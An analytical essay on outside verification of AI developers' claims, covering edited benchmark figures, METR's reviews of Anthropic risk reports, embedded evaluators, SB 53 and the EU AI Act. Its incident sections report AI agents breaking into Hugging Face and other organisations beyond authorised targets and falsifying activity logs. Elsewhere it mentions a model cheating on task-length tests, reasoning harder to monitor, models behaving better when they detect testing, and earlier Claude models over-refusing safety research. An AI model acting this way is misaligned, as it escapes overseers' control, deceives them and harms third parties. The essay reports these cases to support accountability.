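OpenAI's figures are accurate on the broadest independent measure in its table, the Intelligence Index, which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. OpenAI listed Astra at 61.2, Sol at 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. According to The Next Web, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61, the same as its predecessor and five points behind Fable 5.1. These scores are hard to reconcile with the opening line of the same OpenAI page, which calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Artificial Analysis later revised the index, and on the new version, announced on 7 September, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for the lead.

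Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five figures had changed after publication, The Next Web reports. The listed hallucination rate for Astra, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The listed score for Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, went from 87.8% to 78% and finally to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run.

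Three of the changes The Next Web cites improved the scores of Astra's competitors, including two Anthropic models, so its examples don't support its view that the changes mostly favoured Astra. The stronger complaint is that readers had to find the edits for themselves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data company, suggested that developers say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. Anthropic already does something like this in the changelogs of its system cards.

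Outsiders can also discover when a company tested one model and released another. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal build, and Yann LeCun later said the company had fudged the results.

None of these methods works on a private test. OpenAI claims that Astra is its most aligned model, meaning the one that most reliably does what people intend, and supports the claim with a table of six results. Four come from tests labelled internal, and the table gives figures for Anthropic's models on only one of them. Anka Reuel, who led two of the studies of reporting practices, and Mike Hardy, also of Stanford, looked up the hallucination test in Astra's system card and found "barely any details about the evaluation". The card doesn't give the number of questions.

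On the same launch page, OpenAI admitted that it had found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, a decline it said it took seriously. Outsiders would have struggled to learn this on their own. A company can disclose unfavourable results from its private tests, but readers depend on it to do so.

### Testing before release

Outside evaluators can see more than customers if a company gives them access to a model before launch. They work under terms such as METR's ten business days with Anthropic's model and OpenAI's right to approve what METR wrote about GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that until recently evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release.

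Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, gives three reasons why this is too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the most serious risks arise during that time. The danger also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to problems, which a test of the model alone can't measure. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

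The July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, supports the first point, because one of the two OpenAI models involved was still unreleased. Apollo was seeking the deeper access it recommends, so it has an interest in the argument, but the argument can still be judged on its merits.

METR tried to avoid this problem with a review that was not tied to any launch. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. All four companies volunteered for the review, which was a pilot. Taking part was still a notable step for Google and Meta, whose safety frameworks do not provide for outside audits.

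The report opens with a statement that, except where METR noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals almost nothing a company wants to keep secret, and without it readers could not tell whether the missing parts matter.

Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute found that earlier Claude models were especially likely to refuse to help with AI safety research. Anthropic cited this finding when it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 refused much less often. METR reviewed the claim and at first objected that Anthropic had not explained the improvement. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained it privately, but the public cannot check that explanation.

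### Reading the company's own papers

METR has gone further by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low. Its first review, METR (2025), covered a pilot report on sabotage, meaning actions by a model that help cause a later catastrophe. METR read the full and redacted drafts and judged the redactions justified on balance. Two more reviews, both about Claude Opus 4.6, followed in spring 2026.

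Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text on 11 February for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for one. METR objected mildly to two of these reasons. It said that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the safety passage also concerned Anthropic's own security. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm, but found that the cuts had little influence on its conclusions.

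METR, an independent reader, found that Anthropic mostly had legitimate reasons for what it withheld from this report. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the other material it supplied in private.

The second review of that spring, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concerned the danger that a model could take over scientific research, including research on AI. METR's verdicts in the two reviews show a pattern:

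| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk from its misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agrees |
| It is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| It is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
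| That is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |

METR accepted the main conclusions of both reports but not the arguments for them. It said the evidence in the second report was "inadequate to establish" the conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen no other evidence. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Evidence from public use is available only after release, and Anthropic had to make its judgment earlier.

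#### The survey of sixteen employees

The weakest evidence in both reports was the same survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Anthropic relied mainly on this survey because Opus 4.6 had become too capable for most of the company's tests of independent work to be useful. The survey asked whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

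The survey's lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the results would have been the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at zero. This is a serious flaw for a risk that Anthropic describes as very low. Staff also read at the start of the survey that it was a main input for ruling the higher safety level in or out, and METR thought this framing could push answers down.

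Five of the 16 had at first given a more worrying answer. Three had called such a replacement likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misread the threshold or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model. Anthropic disclosed the original answers in the system card. In March METR worried that these conversations had pressured the five, but after seeing summaries of the conversations, it found no reason to think the pressure had been strong.

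But METR also found that one of the five had never directly given the lower answer. Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. In a summary published on 8 May, METR (2026) called this a significant issue with how the company had presented its evidence. An accurate version would have said that fifteen people answered "unlikely" after the follow-up and one did not answer.

The error is small, and Anthropic was expected to correct it, but METR had missed it earlier despite being a careful reviewer with private access to the company. METR's own review in March stated that all five employees changed their answers to negative ones. It found the mistake only when it returned to the same survey with more documents.

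#### Errors in both directions

Through private access, METR also learned of a problem in the sabotage report that made the model look more dangerous than it probably was. Anthropic had published a high score for Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic then told METR that the experiments had flaws and that the model's real performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried about undetected errors in the rest of the report.

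METR disagreed most with Anthropic's tests for hidden misaligned goals. Many of these tests use invented scenarios, and METR expected the model to be able to tell that they were artificial. METR also listed bad behaviour that the tests had missed. For example, while measuring how long a task each model could complete, it caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and its predecessor in five. The comparison is rough because METR's methods for the two models were not identical.

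Anthropic revised its sabotage report after reading METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published both versions of its review and recommended that readers start with the one on the original report. Readers who saw only the corrected text would have thought better of Anthropic's first version than it deserved.

In both cases, Anthropic held a general veto over publication as well as the right to redact. It did not use the veto, and its only redaction led METR to reword one minor point about how the model's training had changed. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

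The process was also slow compared with the pace of the industry. METR (2026) published the sabotage review a month after Anthropic shared the report. The second review took two months, and by the time it came out, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the report nor the review covered.

The reviews did not become routine either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but did not.

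### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a looser promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

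Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, was awkward because Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, which also agreed to pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In Gujarat, plants that chose and paid their own auditors got flattering reports. Accenture may well do honest work, but it has the same incentives as those auditors and more business to lose.

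METR is in a stronger position. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says the six receive company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encouraged staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

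Anthropic gave up its general veto over what METR publishes, which it still had five months earlier. It can now ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture, and METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

OpenAI took longer, and had a dispute with staff in the meantime. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissals may discourage other employees from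 talking to evaluators.

On 16 November the company named its evaluators in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements differ a good deal from Anthropic's with METR, and from one another:

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Redaction of narrow categories |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Narrow questions of biological safety | Needs Anthropic's permission to publish |
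| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, on agreed terms |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment | Only models, documents and researchers approved in advance |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

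(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour.)

Apollo's terms with OpenAI limit what it can publish. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects the reader's ability to judge the result. It can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

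Critics compared all this with what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes OpenAI's own concession that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

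Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord and is worth having, since the evaluators are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. But he thinks it does not keep Altman's pledge of 12 September, because it does not give the evaluators an employee's access. OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not the pledge, and other companies have similarly measured themselves against the easier version of a promise.

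Goodfire's inclusion is the hardest to justify as an outside check. Its main audience is OpenAI's own research staff, and Mowshowitz considers the arrangement close to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

At the end of November the programme at OpenAI was still too new to judge by its findings, and Apollo's four months run into 2027. If Apollo reports something unwelcome to OpenAI, that will be better evidence of its independence than the terms of the contract.

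### Incidents as tests of disclosure

When a model causes harm outside the company, outsiders can compare what happened with what the company said and when it said it. In the best-documented case, which began on 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over three days during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been breached, before anyone had publicly connected the attack with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The public learned this from OpenAI itself, which disclosed it within the week.

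Four or five days is quick for such an embarrassing disclosure, but we would expect that speed because OpenAI had little choice. Hugging Face, the victim, had already gone public and was trying to find out who had attacked it. We can't tell from this case what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

OpenAI published its technical report about a month after promising it to Nolan. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published their own investigation. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 had joined the attack.

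The three investigators were unpaid and had little time. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Of the transcripts the team examined, 7% turned out to be spoofed, so even an outsider with complete access to a company's files could be misled by them.

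The incident improved later reporting. OpenAI used it to build a new test, which measures whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was candid in publishing Sol's result, but it published both figures with Astra, so customers did not see Sol's until OpenAI had a better model to sell.

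#### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so the earliest breach may have happened three months or more before the announcement.

In that period, on 9 June, Anthropic published a long system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was one of the Claude models involved in breaking into real companies. The public had no account of the break-ins until the end of July, so a customer who read the card before then could not have known about them. Whether this was concealment depends on when Anthropic found out. If its staff had not yet noticed the break-ins in June, the card was incomplete but honest.

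Anthropic made its disclosure before any victim or journalist spoke, but two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement and about a week after OpenAI's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the Hugging Face affair set off a wave of similar admissions. Other developers had an obvious reason to search their own records that month and to report what they found before someone else did. I would not call Anthropic's disclosure forced, but it was not independent of these events either.

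By October METR was also investigating Anthropic's breaches. Periodic reports are a poor substitute for such an investigation. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, had a cut-off date of 15 July, two weeks before the company publicly disclosed the breaches.

ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face incident. It does not say when the intrusion happened or when the company informed the Australian authorities, so readers cannot tell from its report whether the disclosure was prompt.

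#### Who found what

The sources of these facts are worth separating, because a company's silence matters less if others can find things out without it:

| Fact | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|
| The break-in at Hugging Face | The victim |
| OpenAI's responsibility for it | OpenAI, after the victim's announcement |
| Claude's breaches of three organisations | Anthropic |
| The edits to Astra's published scores | A journalist |
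| The mixed harnesses in Astra's comparison | The benchmark's operator and journalists |
| The miscounted survey answer | METR, from information Anthropic supplied |
| The flawed SHADE-Arena result | Anthropic, in private, to METR |

Outsiders working from public material found problems in how companies presented information. Facts about what happened inside a company came from the company itself or from a reviewer it had let in, except in the case of the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim was able to detect.

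### Why nobody can calculate a rate of concealment

Outsiders cannot tell from known incidents what share of all incidents a company disclosed, because they do not know the total. Suppose they know of four incidents at one developer, three that it announced and one that a victim exposed. The public record would be the same whether the developer had disclosed three of four incidents or three of forty.

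In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. No court has tested the allegation yet. Even if the number is right, outsiders can't calculate a rate from it without knowing what counted as an incident and which of the 80 OpenAI had already made public.

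The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. An attack on another company leaves a victim with its own records and a reason to complain, but there is no such victim when a model deceives its developer during training. Any public list will therefore consist mostly of incidents with outside victims, even if incidents without them are far more common.

A report can also omit incidents because the company never noticed them. At the time of the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic monitored about 10% of its internal use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and METR recommended monitoring nearly all of it. A developer that follows this advice will find more incidents and, if it is honest, report more, so it would look worse than a careless rival on a simple count of incidents.

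The researchers in Gujarat could calculate how often auditors lied because they repeated a random fifth of the readings. An evaluator could similarly draw a random sample from a developer's internal incident records, check how many of the incidents were made public and how long that took, and publish only the totals. The evaluator would need to choose the sample itself. METR's access at Anthropic might allow this, but OpenAI's lists of approved staff and documents would make it difficult. The sample would still miss incidents that the company never recorded.

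## What legal duties to report and audit have changed

Evaluators inside a company see only what the company agrees to show them. A government can demand more, and California began to do so on 1 January 2026 under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which does not require audits.

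### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. It deals only with "catastrophic risk", the danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

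A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework, review it every year and comply with it;
- publish a transparency report before or at the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months;
- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury;
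- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its own framework.

Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of these duties, for up to $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company in the "large" group.

The law makes some formerly voluntary content compulsory and leaves the rest to the developer:

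| Content | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Compulsory and binding on the developer |
| Safety report at release | Compulsory, and a system card is enough |
| Results of catastrophic-risk tests | Compulsory, but only in summary |
| Testing by outsiders | Optional, but the developer must state how far outsiders were involved |
| Level of each capability threshold | The developer's choice |
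| Promise to pause | Optional, but binding if it is in the framework |
| Prompts, test methods and human comparison scores | Optional |
| Risks from internal use | Summary to the state, not the public |
| Bias, energy use and working conditions | Not covered |

According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A system card could therefore satisfy the law and still fail most of the STREAM checklist for chemical and biological tests. A separate California law that took effect the same day requires some disclosure about training data.

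SB 53 improves on voluntary practice by making redactions easier to notice. A developer may remove trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. However, the public report only has to summarise the risk assessments, and the developer doesn't have to account for details it left out of the summary.

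The ban on false statements gives accuracy some legal force, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's miscounted survey answer would probably be exempt, since the error was small and the company supplied the documents that exposed it. Finding false statements is the harder problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

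The law's defenders accept that verification is unfinished. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, written with twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check it. The report calls for California to strengthen its system of evaluation and to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. (One of the authors has since moved to the state's Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic.)

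### The incident that did not count

The summer's break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of the duty to report incidents. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

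Three of the law's four definitions of a critical incident require actual harm, in most cases death or injury, and there is no sign that the break-in caused harm on that scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their activity logs during a test of hacking, not deception, so the exclusion may not apply. The question would then be whether the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether California's law, or similar ones in New York and Illinois, required a report.

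Even a compulsory report might have told the public very little. CalMatters (2025) explains that Californians can't obtain incident reports through public records requests, though officials may send redacted versions to the legislature and the governor. From 2027 the state will produce a yearly summary without company names. The law could still improve what officials know.

Later in August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had once opposed the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. This would cover a case like Hugging Face, but monitoring helps the public only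 if developers must also report what they find.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the release violated OpenAI's safety framework and therefore the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the case as a possible first test of SB 53.

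OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, and its framework provides for two kinds of safeguard at that level. The first protects against people misusing the model. OpenAI had taken such steps, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). The second protects against misalignment, where the model itself might deceive its developers, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without the second kind.

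OpenAI replied that the second kind was necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the new model's system card.

#### What the framework required

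The framework dates from April 2025, and its wording partly supports each side. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis of that version, reports that High cyber capability triggers the requirement for misalignment safeguards when OpenAI uses a model internally on a large scale. It also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that a model is safe. The second point favours the Midas Project, because if low autonomy is one way to meet the requirement, OpenAI has to make that case in its account of the safeguards and can't argue that low autonomy meant the requirement never applied.

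But the framework also discusses long-range autonomy separately, where it lists a "potential response" of requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in one of the main risk categories. This fits OpenAI's reading that both conditions are necessary. The same analysis called it unclear whether High cyber capability was enough by itself.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. I think the ambiguity was real, since a critic of OpenAI had noticed it well before the company had a release to defend. But it doesn't excuse the timing, because OpenAI had about ten months to correct the text and published its preferred reading only with the first model for which the difference mattered.

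#### Whether the model was autonomous

OpenAI's interpretation helps it only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project argued that this evidence could not prove the model lacked such autonomy, because OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently.

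The system card contains evidence for both sides. In the cybersecurity section, OpenAI writes that the model's steady progress through long simulated attacks suggests "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". But the model solved none of the challenges from Irregular, an outside security company, that required it to plan and carry out attacks in several stages. A model can also become more autonomous without reaching whatever level OpenAI had in mind.

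OpenAI was more cautious about cybersecurity than about long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because its tests had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would have needed the disputed safeguards even on its own reading.

#### Who decides what counts as a breach

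SB 53 makes a company's framework binding, but the company writes the framework, is the first to interpret it and holds most of the evidence about whether it complied. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice, describe it honestly and change it when necessary.

The attorney general could still dispute OpenAI's reading in court. The law's good-faith exception covers false statements, not failures to follow a framework, so acting in good faith would not by itself excuse a breach. But a court would first have to decide what the framework meant. In contract disputes, courts often interpret unclear wording against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks, and adding one would give companies a reason to write them clearly.

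A company that materially modifies its framework is legally required to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it does not have to do so for a mere clarification. OpenAI put its clarification in a system card, and the version of OpenAI's framework that the Future of Life Institute assessed in July was still the one from April 2025.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), though his office's active case at the time concerned sexual images made with xAI's chatbot. He later opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of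 Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announces a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents but mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex.

Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* points out that a subpoena is not a finding that OpenAI broke a rule. Bonta went further in November and filed a lawsuit over alleged losses of control at OpenAI. The state's public action has therefore centred on incidents in which models did something alarming, whereas the Midas Project's complaint concerned a missing precaution. If that pattern continues, companies will have less reason to fear breaking a framework when nothing visibly goes wrong.

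### The EU's duties and code of practice

The EU AI Act covers more models than SB 53. Since 2 August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information about their models to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and sets no minimum revenue for providers.

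Only the summary of training data has to be public. Most of the other information goes to the European Commission's AI Office, often only on request, or to the businesses that use the model.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole code that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer signed either. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act, but they have to show the AI Office in some other way that they do.

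Under the code's safety chapter, a company gives the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. It has to publish summaries of them only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral had still published no safety framework in June 2026, but that doesn't necessarily break the code, because the public can't tell whether Mistral gave one to the AI Office. The code also sets shorter deadlines than California does for reporting some incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

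In August 2026 the Commission gained powers to demand documents, test models, order a company to fix or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could owe up to $600 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

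These powers are too new to judge by their results. The Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act, on X, in December 2025, two years after it opened the case. The threat of a fine may already influence companies, but a few months without a fine would not show that they were complying.

### Who chooses the auditor

A regulator that receives a report still has to find out whether it is true. The main legal proposals differ in how they bring in an outsider:

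| Rule | Who chooses the outsider | What the outsider examines | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | The developer | Compliance with the law, every year | A redacted audit report |
| SB 53 | The developer, if it wants one | Whatever the developer asks | How far outsiders were involved |
| SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | The developer, from bodies approved by the attorney general | The developer's control of risks | No full audit report, though the bodies report yearly to the state |
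| EU code, safety chapter | The developer, with exceptions | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | A summary where necessary |
| EU AI Act, Commission's own checks | The Commission | Compliance or systemic risk | Nothing automatically |
| White House accord, 2026 | The company | Internal controls | Whatever the company decides |

Except in the Commission's own checks, the developer would normally pay the outsider. None of these rules goes as far as the Gujarat trial, which assigned auditors at random and paid them centrally. The Commission comes closest because it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, who do not depend on the developer for their next job.

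As introduced, California's SB 813 made certification voluntary but gave developers certified by an approved private body some protection against lawsuits over harm their models caused. These bodies might have competed for customers by being lenient, though the attorney general could withdraw approval from a body that lost its independence. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, in its 2025 form required AI auditors to enrol with the state, limited their conflicts of interest and let people report misconduct. The register could make audits more trustworthy, but the bill did not oblige AI developers to commission them.

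New York and Illinois have followed much of California's model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it leaves the use of outside assessors largely to the developer. Illinois's SB 315 also requires developers to report critical incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among such bills on publishing and implementing safety frameworks.

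At the federal level there is only the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which no law enforces. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed it in September 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that it was described as a "statement of principles" under which the companies voluntarily accept "robust internal controls". According to the Associated Press, it also covers an external auditor and a board committee.

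Compulsory audits would matter most for subjects a company prefers to exclude. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, Mission Local reports. They could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregularities in May. An auditor with a legal mandate could have asked what the company knew then. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is hard to prove because the law never took effect, but its yearly audit would at least have required an outsider to examine the company's own safety procedures.

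SB 53's whistleblower protections fill only part of this gap. They cover staff who work on critical risks when they disclose certain dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The law does not include outside evaluators among these recipients. Whatever the truth about OpenAI's dismissals in October, a law that relies on whistleblowers should make clear whether they may speak to outside evaluators.

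### Whether the duties changed what companies publish

The best evidence that the laws helped is that the long delays of 2025 between a model's release and its card have not recurred among the major releases of 2026 whose dates are known. Under SB 53, a developer also can't avoid a report by saying that a model isn't at the frontier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. The duty applies to any new or substantially modified model that exceeds the computing threshold, though usually only the developer knows exactly how much computing power it used.

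The timing does not show that the Californian law, SB 53, changed what companies report. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 with a full card in November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, but it had already done the same with Opus 4 in May. xAI published its late Grok 4 card and a fuller safety framework in August 2025, the month the EU's duties began. It had also just been criticized publicly for releasing the model without a card, so the EU duties and the criticism could each explain the change, and the same is true of Google.

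DeepSeek is a useful comparison because it signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU code. It had no system card for R1 in 2025 but did have a card for V4-Pro in 2026. California's main duties probably do not apply to DeepSeek, so the change suggests that industry custom or customer expectations also played a part. The EU Act may still have influenced DeepSeek if it wanted to sell in Europe.

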